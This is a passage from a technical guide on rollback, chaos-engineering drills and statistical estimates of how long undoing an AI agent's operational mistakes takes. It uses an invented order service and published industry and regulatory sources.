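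On GKE, the customer has to request the two-step upgrade, because the ordinary one doesn't offer this kind of rollback. If the customer then does nothing, GKE completes the upgrade when the rollback window ends, and the upgrade can no longer be rolled back. A six-hour window that opens on Friday evening will end before anyone returns on Monday. In Fan and Zhou's sample output, the rollback takes about eight minutes.

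EKS gives customers time to try the new features, but during that time they may create data that depends on those features. EKS checks the cluster before a rollback and blocks the rollback if it finds a serious problem or cannot determine whether there is one. Customers can override these checks, but not the seven-day limit. If they override the checks, AWS does not guarantee that the rollback is safe, and incompatible records stay in the database.

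An EKS rollback does not revert applications or add-ons, and customers who manage their own groups of worker machines have to roll those back first. CloudFormation, an AWS tool that sets up infrastructure from a template, rolls back to the earlier template when an update fails, but that does not return the cluster to its earlier Kubernetes version.

According to InfoQ, in July 2026 Microsoft's Azure supported rollback for groups of worker machines but not for the control plane. The new methods can also introduce faults. Google Cloud's *GKE known issues* lists one in which certain clusters may create new machines with the older version during a two-step upgrade, and another part of the system then detects a mismatch.

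### Rolling back or fixing forward

Some engineers prefer to fix forward, which means leaving the new release in place and correcting the fault with another change. This is the natural choice in the cache example, because rolling back does not repair the bad entries. Fixing forward also avoids running old code on new data.

AI has strengthened the case for testing rollback before release. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues explain how Google is adapting its operations to AI-written code, which some organisations hope will quadruple their output. When dozens of changes go out in quick succession, returning to the last good version removes all of them, including unrelated bug fixes and security patches. The paper recommends switching off the faulty feature with a flag, or having AI write and release a targeted patch.

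More changes also make it more likely that a rollback will fail. Suppose that each change has a 1 per cent chance of writing data that the old release cannot read, independently of the others. For a release with n changes, the chance that at least one of them blocks the rollback is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The risk that a release cannot be rolled back is about 10 per cent with 10 changes and 33 per cent with 40. A company that makes four times as many changes on the same release schedule would more than triple this risk.

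A team could instead release more often. If each release contains one change, a rollback removes only that change, provided somebody notices the fault before the next release goes out. Engineers can also reverse a single change and keep the later ones, although this fails if the later changes depend on the reversed one.

A serious weakness of fixing forward is that somebody has to find the cause first. To roll back, an engineer only needs to know that the trouble began with the release. *SREGym* found that agents often get the cause wrong, and a patch based on a wrong diagnosis adds a second fault. People make the same mistake under pressure. Zhang and colleagues describe how a leap-day bug took down Microsoft's Azure on 29 February 2012. The developers rushed out a fix, but it was incompatible with a network component and caused a second outage, which lasted three hours.

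Turning off a feature flag is quicker than shipping a patch and undoes less than a rollback. Google used an off switch to limit its June 2025 outage. But the code that runs when a flag is off becomes less familiar over time, as an old release does, and Knight's losses began when a flag switched on forgotten code. Teams that rely on flags should also test their systems with the flags off.

For most releases, rollback is the better first response if the team has tested it and the release can still be undone, because the team doesn't need to diagnose the fault first. Before rolling back, an engineer or agent can list the changes that would be removed, which takes seconds and shows whether they include security patches. If the release has already changed a data format, or the fault is in the data, a feature flag or a patch is likely to be safer. A team that has tested neither a rollback nor a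 patch will have to choose during an outage between a rollback that may fail and a patch written in ten minutes that may also fail.

### Audit the rollback paths

A company can check how well it has tested its rollback paths by asking when each one last ran, on which version, who ran it and what happened. The following answers for the order service are invented.

| Action to undo | Last run | Version | Run by | Result |
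|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revert a configuration value | Last week | Current release | Engineer on call | Passed |
| Drain one cell | Four months ago | Three releases ago | An engineer who has since left | Passed, but nobody recorded the time |
| Promote the shared database replica | Last month | Current release | Database team | Passed the completion test |
| Drop a database column | Never | | | |

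A test passed on an old version may no longer be valid. If any of the three releases since the last drain changed how cells start up or share traffic, the company should treat that path as untested. The version also has to be exact. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that when Google evaluates its operations agent, a suggestion to "rollback" earns no credit unless it matches details such as the specific program and version. The tester's name matters because a rollback that worked for a database administrator may have depended on permissions or knowledge that others lack.

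The result of a rollback test should come from checking the running system, since deployment records can be wrong. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, describe a case in which the rollback routine crashes and the new version keeps running, but the record shows that the system has rolled back. They injected 1,200 failures into a deployment system. In half of the trials, the system tried to restore the old version before recording the outcome, and the record matched the running version in all 600. In the other half, it left the partly installed version running after a failure, and the record was correct in only 200. The design does not cover a machine that stops in the middle of the rollback, so even a company that adopts it should check which version its servers are running before it records a pass.

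## Time real restores in game days and chaos experiments

After the audit, the company that runs the invented order service has two obvious drills to schedule: draining a cell and restoring a dropped column. It also needs to repeat the replica promotion.

A drill can stand alone or form part of a game day. Either way, it has nine steps.

1. Choose one action and its completion test. If two actions go wrong at once, nobody can tell which of them made the recovery slow.
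2. Predict the recovery time and the data loss, and write the prediction down. People who see the result first tend to remember having expected it.
3. Limit the tenants exposed, for example to one cell or a small random share of shoppers. A drill on a copy of the system exposes none.
4. Set a stop condition, a measurable limit such as an error rate at which a named person or a program ends the drill.
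5. Make sure a second way back exists and that somebody has tried it, because the first one may not work.
6. Take the action, using the same command and permissions as the agent. If the drill is about recovering from a failure instead of a wrong action, inject the fault.
7. Record when each stage ends. An observer should do this, since the people repairing the system will be busy.
8. Verify the result with the completion test.
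9. Compare the times with the prediction, look for the cause of each large difference, and schedule the next drill.

### A complete drill of the replica promotion

The order service's slowest drill, which took 90 minutes, went as follows. Like the service, it is invented.

The team practiced undoing a mistaken promotion of the shared database replica, using the completion test it had already written. It predicted that recovery would take 40 minutes and lose no orders. The team could not limit the drill to a few tenants, because a promotion moves all four cells at once, so it kept real shops out entirely. It built full-size copies of both databases and the four cells, and replayed a day's recorded traffic at its original speed of 50 writes a second.

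An engineer outside the drill watched the production service and could cut the copy off from the network. The drill would stop if the copy sent any message to a real shop or the payment company, or if production showed an unusual error rate. After three hours, the engineer would end the drill and record a failed undo. As a second way to recover, the team took snapshots of both databases that morning and loaded them to check that they worked.

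At 10:00, the organiser promoted the replica with the agent's own command and sent the on-call engineer the agent's usual message about a repaired fault. A few minutes later, a colleague playing a shop owner asked about a missing order. The on-call engineer realised the promotion was wrong, decided to reverse it and called in a database engineer. Once they had access, they ran the script that copies the missing orders and switches the cells back. The completion test passed at 11:30.

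| Stage | Predicted minutes | Measured minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | 2 | 6 |
| Decide | 2 | 4 |
| Gain access | 1 | 3 |
| Execute and resynchronise | 23 | 55 |
| Warm up | 2 | 12 |
| Verify | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 90 |

The script accounts for 32 of the 50 extra minutes, although it ran at exactly the expected speed. It copies 3,750 writes a minute to the original database, but shoppers add another 3,000 in that time, so it gains only 750. Had it started 5 minutes after the promotion, as the team predicted, it would have had 15,000 writes to catch up on and needed 20 minutes. It started after 13 minutes, with 39,000 writes waiting, and needed

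39,000 / 750 = 52 minutes.

Switching the cells back takes another 3 minutes in both cases. Each minute of delay before the script starts adds 4 minutes of copying. A script twice as fast would shrink the backlog by 4,500 writes a minute and clear the same 39,000 writes in under 9 minutes.

The team also underestimated how long the idle database would take to warm up.

The company can now fill in a row of its undo-cost record. The undo took 90 minutes, lost no data and reached 400 simulated tenants and 240 hosts. It required just under three hours of work by two engineers, left two orders with new numbers, and succeeded in this one attempt.

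### How the conditions change the result

The same drill would have looked much better at night. Even if the engineers again needed 13 minutes before they could start the script, the copying time would depend on the traffic.

| Writes per minute | Writes waiting after 13 minutes | Time to copy them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (night) | 19,500 | 9 minutes |
| 3,000 (ordinary day) | 39,000 | 52 minutes |
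| 3,600 (busy lunchtime) | 46,800 | 5 hours 12 minutes |
| 3,750 or more | 48,750 or more | The script never catches up |

A fifth more traffic turns a slow recovery into one that lasts all afternoon. A quiet hour is still a sensible time for a first production drill because fewer shoppers are at risk, but the company should record the load with the result. *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) reports that Facebook runs its drills at both peak and off-peak times for this reason.

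Restore times from small samples of data are similarly misleading. Suppose a restore takes 12 minutes for 100 GB and 20 minutes for 200 GB. That suggests 4 fixed minutes plus 8 for every 100 GB, so 1,000 GB should take 84 minutes. Multiplying the 100 GB time by ten would instead give 120. Both estimates will be too low if the full restore saturates a disk or network link that the small ones did not.

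Running the drill on a copy of production can shorten or lengthen the restore time. A copy has no other work competing for its disks, which speeds up the restore, but companies often build copies from cheaper equipment, as GitLab did, which can slow it. Krishnan (2012), in *Weathering the Unexpected*, warns that a test environment's settings may also differ a lot from those in production. AWS (2020) recommends holding game days on replicas that a tool builds from a template, which should keep the settings close, and having staff carry out the real actions instead of talking them through. Even a perfect copy has no real shoppers, and a test system usually stands in for the payment company.

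Advance notice of a drill shortens the stages before anyone runs a command. An engineer who knows that the drill starts at 10:00 will notice the wrong promotion almost immediately. In the order service, each minute saved in these stages takes five minutes off the total, one of waiting and four of copying. An unannounced drill gives a more realistic time but may coincide with a real incident. Many companies would do well to announce the week but not the hour.

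Who runs the drill matters as much, because the specialist who wrote the script will finish sooner than whoever is on call on a Sunday, and may not notice steps missing from the instructions. It makes sense to have specialists run the first drill, to find out whether the undo works at all, and to record the time from a later drill run by ordinary on-call staff.

### What large companies found

Amazon started its GameDay exercises in the early 2000s. Organisers told staff a few months ahead that a data centre would go down, but not which one or exactly when, and then cut its power. Engineers used the notice to look for weak points, so any failures during the exercise exposed weak points they had missed. Some exercises also took down monitoring or management systems that staff needed for the recovery. According to AWS, Amazon's product search team later moved from load tests in production to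 its own GameDay and then to many large chaos experiments.

O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* dates Google's Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) to 2006. Krishnan describes it as an annual exercise that lasted several days, involved hundreds of staff and deliberately excluded key experts and leaders. In one scenario, testers simulated an earthquake near Google's Californian headquarters by taking down a data centre that ran internal systems and disconnecting the headquarters. Some teams tried to move their services to their own workstations, but these were in the disconnected offices, and a failure of the login systems locked most teams out of them anyway. Offices elsewhere were supposed to receive the alerts instead, but the setting that redirects alerts depended on a system that was down.

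Written plans did little to help. Google had an emergency communications plan, but in the first exercise only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next exercise more than 100 people found it and called in, but the line could hold only 40. At a data centre running on generators, staff needed to buy diesel and did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card. In another Google exercise, testers switched off a data centre and many of its machines did not come back. Engineers took a night and a day to discover that the system had run out of network addresses to assign.

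Netflix automatically runs much smaller experiments. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of testing the prediction that people can still watch films if the service that remembers where they stopped watching fails. The platform picks 1 per cent of users at random, makes every call to that service fail for them, and compares them with another 1 per cent for whom it works. Each group has its own small set of servers.

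The platform counts how many people in each group manage to start a video and stops the experiment if the fault hurts too many of them. It receives these counts every second, because Netflix's main monitoring data is typically five minutes old. Experiments run only between 9 and 5 on weekdays, and together they may affect at most 5 per cent of the traffic in any region.

The experiments exposed wrongly set timeouts (how long a program waits for an answer) and services that were more critical than their owners had intended. In one experiment, a delay of about 900 milliseconds occupied every worker thread in a component, which then gave only its standard fallback answer for a while. The timeout was too long for the number of threads, which is easy to miss when checking each setting separately. Basiri and colleagues found some mismatched timeouts without an experiment, by displaying the settings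 side by side. A better desk review would presumably have caught those earlier.

Netflix's experiments also missed a failure. Netflix had tested one service by making it return errors, and the rest of the system coped. But the test didn't simulate what happened in a real incident, when all of that service's servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them. The experiments provide little evidence about undo time, because they test whether viewers can do without a service. A company could measure recovery time with the same set-up by ending the fault and timing how long the two groups take to match again.

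Facebook's drills come closest to measuring what it takes to undo an agent's action. Its Maelstrom system moves traffic away from a failing data centre and later moves it back. Staff run several drills a week with it on live traffic. Veeraraghavan and colleagues write that the first drills took more than ten hours and were interrupted many times as unknown dependencies emerged. By 2018, Facebook could move all user-facing traffic out of any data centre in less than 40 minutes.

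Returning traffic to a data centre takes longer than draining it, because a drain spreads the load over many data centres while a restore sends it all to one with cold caches. In one real disaster, Facebook needed 10 minutes to move web traffic out of a data centre and 50 minutes to return it. Moving all traffic, including internal services, took 110 minutes out and two hours back. The order service's cell drain has the same problem on a smaller scale, so a company that timed only the drain could underestimate its undo time several times over.

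Restores also failed where drains had gone smoothly. In one drill, operators returned web traffic to a data centre before restoring a service that it relied on. Nobody had known about the dependency, and errors continued for more than five hours, until the operators restored that service too. In a real incident, Facebook reconnected a storage system, which began catching up at more than ten times its normal transfer rate and crowded other services off the network. Veeraraghavan and colleagues found that drills revealed dependencies more reliably than analysing logs and traces did.

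Meta's *Lights out systems on validating instant power loss readiness* (2026) describes cutting power, without advance preparation, to a whole production region, which is a group of data centres that share power and networking. Engineers worked up to this by testing regions not yet in service, copies of production regions and the smallest live regions. They delayed moving work elsewhere for as long as responders usually take in a real incident.

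Meta had to make sure that the programs that start every other service did not depend on a service that had not started yet. It also had to fix a shutdown signal that stopped the program coordinating the shutdown, so some services never received the signal. Meta gives no recovery times, and these exercises have mostly tested storage and databases, not yet regions serving live customer traffic.

All of these accounts come from the companies that ran the programmes, which have more engineers and spare machines than most. The accounts show convincingly what kinds of fault a drill can find, but they are less useful as a guide to how long an undo takes elsewhere, since only Facebook published detailed times.

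### Automatic restores and experiments run by AI

Cloud providers have automated the simplest kind of drill. AWS Backup, for example, can restore a backup on a schedule, record how long the restore took and then delete the restored copy. A test like this would have exposed GitLab's missing exports long before anyone needed them. The recorded time, like a vendor's failover time, leaves out most stages of the undo. AWS's *Operations testing* also recommends holding game days on a fixed schedule and lists database failover among its tests.

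Older chaos engineering tools could inject faults and check the measurements, but engineers still had to design the experiments. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) describes ChaosEater, a set of language-model agents that carry out the whole chaos engineering cycle on systems that run on Kubernetes. An earlier paper, *ChaosEater* (2025), introduced the system, and the later one reports case studies on small and large systems.

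This could make experiments affordable for companies that have no specialists. However, case studies cannot show how often such agents miss an important fault, and Netflix's experience suggests that checking the results may take longer than generating the experiments. When one of its automatic experiments reported a weakness, an engineer had to confirm that it was real, which Basiri and colleagues call tedious. Today's models could probably do much of that checking. The stop condition should still run in a separate program that the agent cannot change. If the same model designs the drills and operates the service, people should add some faults of their own, because the model may miss the same problems in both jobs.

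### What financial regulators require

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Under Article 11, firms must test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year and after any substantive change to the systems behind critical or important functions (Springlex, *Article 11 Response and recovery*). All but the smallest firms must include a switchover from their main systems to the backups in these tests. Article 12 requires periodic tests of backup and restore procedures, as well as checks after a real recovery that the data is intact and consistent between systems (Springlex, 2022).

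EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 requires switchover tests to establish whether critical functions can run on the backup systems for long enough and whether the firm can then return to normal. Recovery plans must set out the conditions for declaring a recovery successful. Tests must also challenge the assumptions behind the plans, and firms must document the results and report any weaknesses to their management body.

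For some institutions, the regulation sets the recovery objective. Central counterparties, which stand between the buyer and the seller in a trade, must be able to recover critical functions within two hours. Trading venues must resume within about two hours and lose almost no data. Article 40 in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* requires firms under a simplified regime to test their backup and restore procedures at least once a year.

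British rules require a financial firm to set an impact tolerance for each important service it provides to customers. This is the most disruption the firm considers tolerable, measured at least partly in time. *SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, requires firms to test whether they can stay within these tolerances in a "severe but plausible" disruption. The scenarios to consider include the corruption or deletion of critical data. Firms must test regularly, and again after a material change or after improvements that followed an earlier test. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, imposes the same basic duty in its rulebook.

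By 31 March 2025, firms had to complete enough testing to stay within their tolerances, according to the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026). Covington's *UK operational resilience rules FCA's findings one year on* (2026) reports that the stronger firms used scenario tests to help set the tolerances.

Scenario tests need not involve a real recovery. The FCA's handbook and the PRA's guidance both list paper exercises and simulations alongside tests on live systems. A firm may therefore complete its tests without measuring the recovery time of some of its services. The EU's switchover requirement is harder to meet with a paper exercise. The UK and EU rules would probably not apply to an order service for small shops, though they would apply to its banks and payment companies.

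### Drills have costs and blind spots

The most practical objection to drills is that they cause outages. Krishnan acknowledges that DiRT did, and that Google sometimes lost revenue as a result. Google reduced the risk by requiring a plan for reversing every test and by staffing a command centre that could step in. It also let teams exempt a service that would certainly fail but counted it as having failed, since an outage would only have confirmed a known weakness.

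These precautions reduce the disruption from drills but don't eliminate it, so the company should weigh it against the benefit. Suppose drills cut the order service's recovery time from 90 minutes to 40. Each real wrong promotion would then cause 50 × 400 = 20,000 fewer tenant-minutes of disruption. A 40-minute drill in production causes 16,000. Monthly production drills would cause 192,000 a year, so they would reduce total disruption only if the agent wrongly promoted the replica at least ten times a year, and an agent that made this mistake so often should not be promoting replicas. One production drill a year is easier to justify, and monthly drills on a copy disrupt no tenants.

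Sceptics also point out that prepared staff make drill results look better. Secret start times and ordinary on-call staff help, but people who know that a drill is coming this week will still watch their screens more closely. In the order service's drill, the time to notice also depended on when a colleague chose to play the shop owner. The company should replace that figure with times from real incidents once it has them. If people usually need 20 minutes to notice a wrong promotion instead of 6, the script starts 14 minutes later and takes 56 minutes longer to copy, so the whole undo takes 160 minutes instead of 90.

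Some actions are impossible to rehearse at full scale. Meta can switch off an entire region because it has others, but the order service cannot crash all 1,200 of its hosts to time the repair. It can time the repair of one 60-host cell and multiply, as long as nothing the cells share becomes a bottleneck. Restores do not always scale, as Atlassian found when it could restore a few customers at a time but had no quick way to restore hundreds. The company should therefore record what it tested, such as 45 minutes for 60 hosts, and mark any figure for 1,200 as an estimate.

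## Estimate undo cost from a small number of drills

The team that runs the invented order service has now practiced undoing a wrong replica promotion in 20 drills, and every drill succeeded. The recovery times, also invented, were 25, 26, 27, 28, 29, 30, 31, 32, 33, 34, 34, 35, 36, 38, 41, 45, 50, 60, 76 and 90 minutes. An undo that fails fairly often could still succeed 20 times in a row, and a real recovery could take longer than any of the drills. Both risks can be estimated with simple arithmetic.

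### How often the undo may still fail

Suppose the undo fails 20 per cent of the time. One drill then has an 80 per cent chance of success, two in a row have a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and 20 in a row have a chance of 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. If the undo fails 5 per cent of the time, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. So 20 successful drills in a row are strong evidence against a failure rate of 20 per cent but very weak evidence against one of 5 per cent.

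Statisticians usually set the limit at the failure rate that would leave only a 5 per cent chance of an unbroken run. If p is the failure rate and n the number of drills, that means

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 drills, p is 13.9 per cent, or about one failure in seven. Dividing 3 by the number of drills gives a quick approximation, here 15 per cent. The result is a 95 per cent upper bound, so companies using this method will set it too low at most 5 times in 100.

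*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small medical trials. In its example, up to 31 per cent of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients take an additional treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90 per cent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 per cent. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such a small trial that a treatment is harmless.

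One failure in 20 drills raises the upper bound to 21.6 per cent, and the team would need 33 drills in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 13.9 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) likewise found that each extra failure significantly increases the testing needed to support the same claim.

After a failure, engineers usually fix the fault and want to restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the old results and assume that the fix changed nothing. If the order service's fifth drill had failed, the team would need 20 more successes to reach a bound of 13.9 per cent with a fresh count, and 28 with the full count. With these simple bounds, however, the more cautious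 choice depends on when the failure occurs. If the 21st drill failed, the team would need only 12 more successes with the full count but still 20 with a fresh one, so it should calculate both and use the larger.

### How long a recovery may take

The slowest drill gives a bound on recovery time. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95 out of 100 recoveries finish. Nobody knows what it is for the order service, but each drill has a 95 per cent chance of finishing within it. The slowest drill is shorter than the 95th percentile only if every drill is, and the chance of that is 0.95ⁿ. The slowest of n drills therefore covers the 95th percentile with a confidence of

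1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With 20 drills, there is a 64 per cent chance that the slowest one exceeds the 95th percentile of undo time. A company that always planned on the slowest of 20 drills would underestimate that percentile about one time in three.

| Successful drills, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Confidence that the slowest drill covers the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 23% |
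| 10 | 25.9% | 40% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 64% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | Almost 100% |

At 40 minutes each, 59 drills take 39 hours and 299 take almost 200, without counting the time to set them up.

The team can also gain confidence from the same number of drills by accepting less coverage, as *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) explains. Its 20 drills give 88 per cent confidence that 90 minutes covers the 90th percentile, and 95 per cent confidence that it covers the 86th, which means up to 13.9 per cent of recoveries could take longer. This matches the bound on failures because the calculation is the same, with "longer than 90 minutes" in place of "failed".

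Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, criticise the use of the largest value as unstable. If a team runs a second batch of the same size, the new maximum has an even chance of exceeding the old one. Pál and Makai simulated 1,000 batches of 59 values from a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile is about 28. The batch maxima ranged from 22 to 132. Nearly all exceeded the percentile, as the formula predicts, but many did so by a wide margin. The slowest drill is therefore a reasonable upper limit for planning but a poor estimate of the percentile itself.

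Pál and Makai prefer to choose a limit first and then count the results within it. For the order service, 18 of the 20 drills took an hour or less. The same kind of calculation as for failures gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 28 per cent of recoveries take more than an hour. No drill met the 15-minute objective. Counting also makes it easy to include a failed undo, which has no recovery time but missed the limit.

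### Why the average misleads

The 20 drills took 40 minutes on average, but 14 took less than that, and the median was 34 minutes. Recovery times are usually skewed like this because a recovery can't take less than zero minutes but can last for hours. If the slowest drill had taken place at a busy lunchtime, when the copying alone takes over five hours, it would have lasted 350 minutes. The average would have risen to 53 minutes, and the median would still be 34.

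Companies often track mean time to recovery (MTTR) to see whether they are improving. In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (Google, 2021), Davidovič tested whether MTTR can show this. He used incident records from three companies, with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents according to Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022). In each simulation, he split a set of incidents into two groups, shortened those in one group by 10 per cent and compared the means.

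The mean often got worse even though every simulation included a real improvement. In the results quoted by Benninghoff (2024) in *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates*, the shortened group had the longer mean in 38 per cent of simulations for company A, 40 per cent for B and 20 per cent for C. The mean improved by at least 15 minutes in only 49, 50 and 64 per cent of simulations, respectively.

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public incident reports, shows the same skew at many more companies. According to ITOps Times, VOID's 2021 edition covered 1,803 reports from 598 organisations and concluded that the mean represents such data badly. The database grew to almost 10,000 reports within about a year. In *Rethinking Reliability* (2022), Nash, who started the database, describes how her team repeated Davidovič's simulation with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten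 companies. The mean rose about a third of the time, even though the incidents had become shorter. Nash adds in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* that only a company with thousands of incidents got a fairly steady result, and even that was sometimes wrong.

Nash also found no correlation between an incident's length and its severity, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. This is less surprising given what companies post on their status pages, such as a 116-hour entry about updating some logs.

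Later data look similar. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) plots 591 Cloudflare incidents from 2025, after excluding billing problems and incidents without clear times. Most were short, but one minor incident lasted about 18 days. The post concludes that the mean has no predictive value. *MTTR* (2024), on the same blog, draws groups of 25 recovery times from one distribution and treats each group as a month. The monthly mean is below 5 minutes at first, jumps to about 12 in the third month and then seems to improve steadily, although the distribution stays the same.

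These results apply less strongly to drills, because a company's incidents have varied causes and vague end points, whereas the order service's drills all reverse the same action and end with the same completion test. The mean is also the right number for estimating total disruption. Ten wrong promotions that each affect 400 tenants and take an average of 40 minutes to undo would cause about 160,000 tenant-minutes of disruption, however much the individual times varied. But 20 drills give only a rough estimate of the mean, and the mean is a bad forecast of the next recovery time.

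The mean recovery time also understates what customers experience, because a long outage affects more of their time than a short one. *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient* (Brooker, 2026) gives an example in which half of recoveries take 30 minutes or less, one in a hundred takes at least ten hours, and the mean is just over an hour. But a customer who needs the service at a random moment of downtime is, on average, in an outage that lasts about six hours and has about three hours left.

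GitLab no longer relies on the mean alone. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of under 30 minutes for the mean time to mitigate an incident. It also calls for more than 80 per cent of serious incidents to be mitigated within 30 minutes and as few as possible to last over an hour. The order service could similarly record the median drill time, the slowest time, the share of drills within a time limit and the number of drills.

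### Twenty drills or one drill twenty times

These bounds all multiply the probabilities of results from separate drills. They are valid only if the drills are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the probability of the next, and if they are run under conditions representative of those in which the company will need the undo.

Suppose the order service's team ran 14 of its 20 drills at night because that was convenient. If the undo has a fault that appears only in heavy traffic, no number of night drills would reveal it. The six daytime drills alone give an upper bound of 39 per cent on the failure rate, and there is only 26 per cent confidence that the slowest of them took at least as long as the daytime 95th percentile.

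*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model that adds a parameter for the chance that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the one before. An undo that fails 20 per cent of the time then has an 80 per cent chance of passing every drill, whether there are 20 or 2,000. If the drills were independent, its chance of passing 20 would be about 1 per cent.

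Real drills will usually fall between these extremes, and a team can rarely be sure where. Salako and Zhao therefore calculated the lowest confidence that could be justified by an assessor who was 5 per cent sure that test results tend to repeat. As successes accumulated, this confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. A very long perfect record can mean that the tests are too easy or that the check for success doesn't work. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, and confidence peaked only after thousands of tests, far more than any company will run as drills. Both explanations are still worth checking. The order service's team could delete one test order during a drill, without telling the people who run the completion test, and see whether they notice that it's missing.

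The team can make its drills more representative by picking start times at random from the hours when the agent is allowed to promote a replica, and adding a few at busy times. It should report the night and daytime results separately if they clearly differ.

### Add incidents, near misses and partial drills

If the team has also reversed two wrong promotions in real incidents, under the same conditions, it can count 22 successes and lower the upper bound from 13.9 to 12.7 per cent. It has to include every real attempt, because staff are more likely to remember and write up the ones that went badly.

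A near miss, such as a wrong promotion that an engineer blocked, doesn't belong in this count because nobody ran the undo, but it can help the company estimate how often the agent makes the mistake. Nash recommends comparing near misses with actual incidents for a similar reason, but admits that people may find it hard to agree on what a near miss is.

Near misses can also reveal that a change has no undo. Nash describes one at GitLab, where an engineer noticed that a database server in the test environment could not reconnect to another service after a restart. A security certificate had expired, and the team had lost the key it needed to issue a new one. Existing connections still worked, but any server that lost its connection could not have reconnected. A restart, which most people would consider harmless, could have caused an outage that the team had no quick way to undo.

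Partial drills test one stage, such as loading a backup or getting access at night. The measured times can replace weak figures in the full estimate, but the team can't just add the stage times, because any delay before the copying starts also makes the copying longer. A successful partial drill provides no evidence about the untested stages.

If the organiser stops a drill after 60 minutes, the team should record "more than 60" rather than 60 or nothing. Leaving out unfinished drills makes recovery look faster, because people stop the slow ones. Without the 90-minute drill, the order service's average would fall from 40 minutes to 37 and its slowest time to 76. In *When the Clock Starts Ticking*, Lefler uses survival analysis to include unfinished recoveries in a simulated set of business disruptions. Medical researchers use the same method for patients who are still alive when a study ends.

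The team may also have reasons to trust the undo before its first drill, such as when the script is a small variation on one that has worked for years. Bayesian statistics includes such knowledge as a prior, an estimate of the failure rate that the team makes in advance and updates with each result. The team can express the prior as a number of imaginary successful drills. If it counts its experience with the older script as 30 successes, it can calculate with 50 drills instead of 20, and the upper bound falls to 5.8 per cent.

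That is a large gain for a company that cannot run 50 drills. But three fifths of the evidence now comes from a judgement, probably made by the people who wrote the script. Salako and Zhao warn that a badly chosen prior can make an assessment dangerously optimistic. They specify only the few beliefs that an assessor can defend, rather than a complete prior, and use the worst result consistent with those beliefs. A simpler precaution is to publish the bound with and without the prior, so that the company can see whether the undo looks acceptable only because of the prior.

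### When a result expires

A drill result applies to the software version, amount of data, permissions and retention period under which the team ran the drill. The retention period is how long the company keeps the backups and logs that the undo needs. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) recommends storing each piece of safety evidence with a version number and a list of the inputs that produced it, so that a program can find the evidence that a change affects. Software build tools already work this way, as *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out. They reuse an earlier result only if its inputs have not changed.

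Under the order service team's rule, a change voids a drill result if the undo runs, reads or otherwise depends on the thing that changed, or if nobody can tell whether it does.

| Change | Record of successes | Recovery times |
|---|---|---|
| New database version, undo script or data format | Void | Void |
| New permissions or accounts | Void until someone has completed a drill with them | Void for the access stage |
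| More data or traffic | Still valid if the undo can keep up | Void once the predicted time has risen by 10 per cent |
| Shorter retention period | Void for mistakes noticed after the new limit | Still valid within the limit |
| No known change for six months | Void | Void |

Most releases don't affect the undo, so the team can keep using its drill results even if it releases every day. The six-month limit is a precaution against changes that nobody thought to list, such as an expiring certificate. A shorter retention period is particularly easy to miss. If the company starts wiping the original database 6 hours after a promotion instead of 24, a drill that begins within minutes will still pass, but an engineer who notices the mistake the next morning won't be able to switch back.

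Void results can still be useful as a prior. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) argues for giving old evidence partial weight. In its example, a self-driving car has completed 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure, and an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer conditions are no worse. The winter record then replaces about 120 summer tests. This ratio of roughly eight to one depends on the example's assumptions, and only the driving conditions change, not the car's software, so a company would need to make its own case before applying the ratio to a new database version.

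The assumption that conditions are no worse also fails when a database grows. Suppose the order service's data and traffic both grow by 6 per cent a month, and so double in a year. The table shows how long it takes to restore a snapshot and to undo a daytime promotion. The restore times use the earlier estimate of 4 minutes plus 8 minutes for every 100 GB, and the undo times assume the script again starts after 13 minutes.

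| Months since the drill | Database size | Writes per minute | Restore a snapshot | Undo a wrong promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 GB | 3,000 | 84 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 2 | 1,124 GB | 3,371 | 94 minutes | 2 h 34 min |
| 3 | 1,191 GB | 3,573 | 99 minutes | 5 hours |
| 4 | 1,262 GB | 3,787 | 105 minutes | Never finishes |
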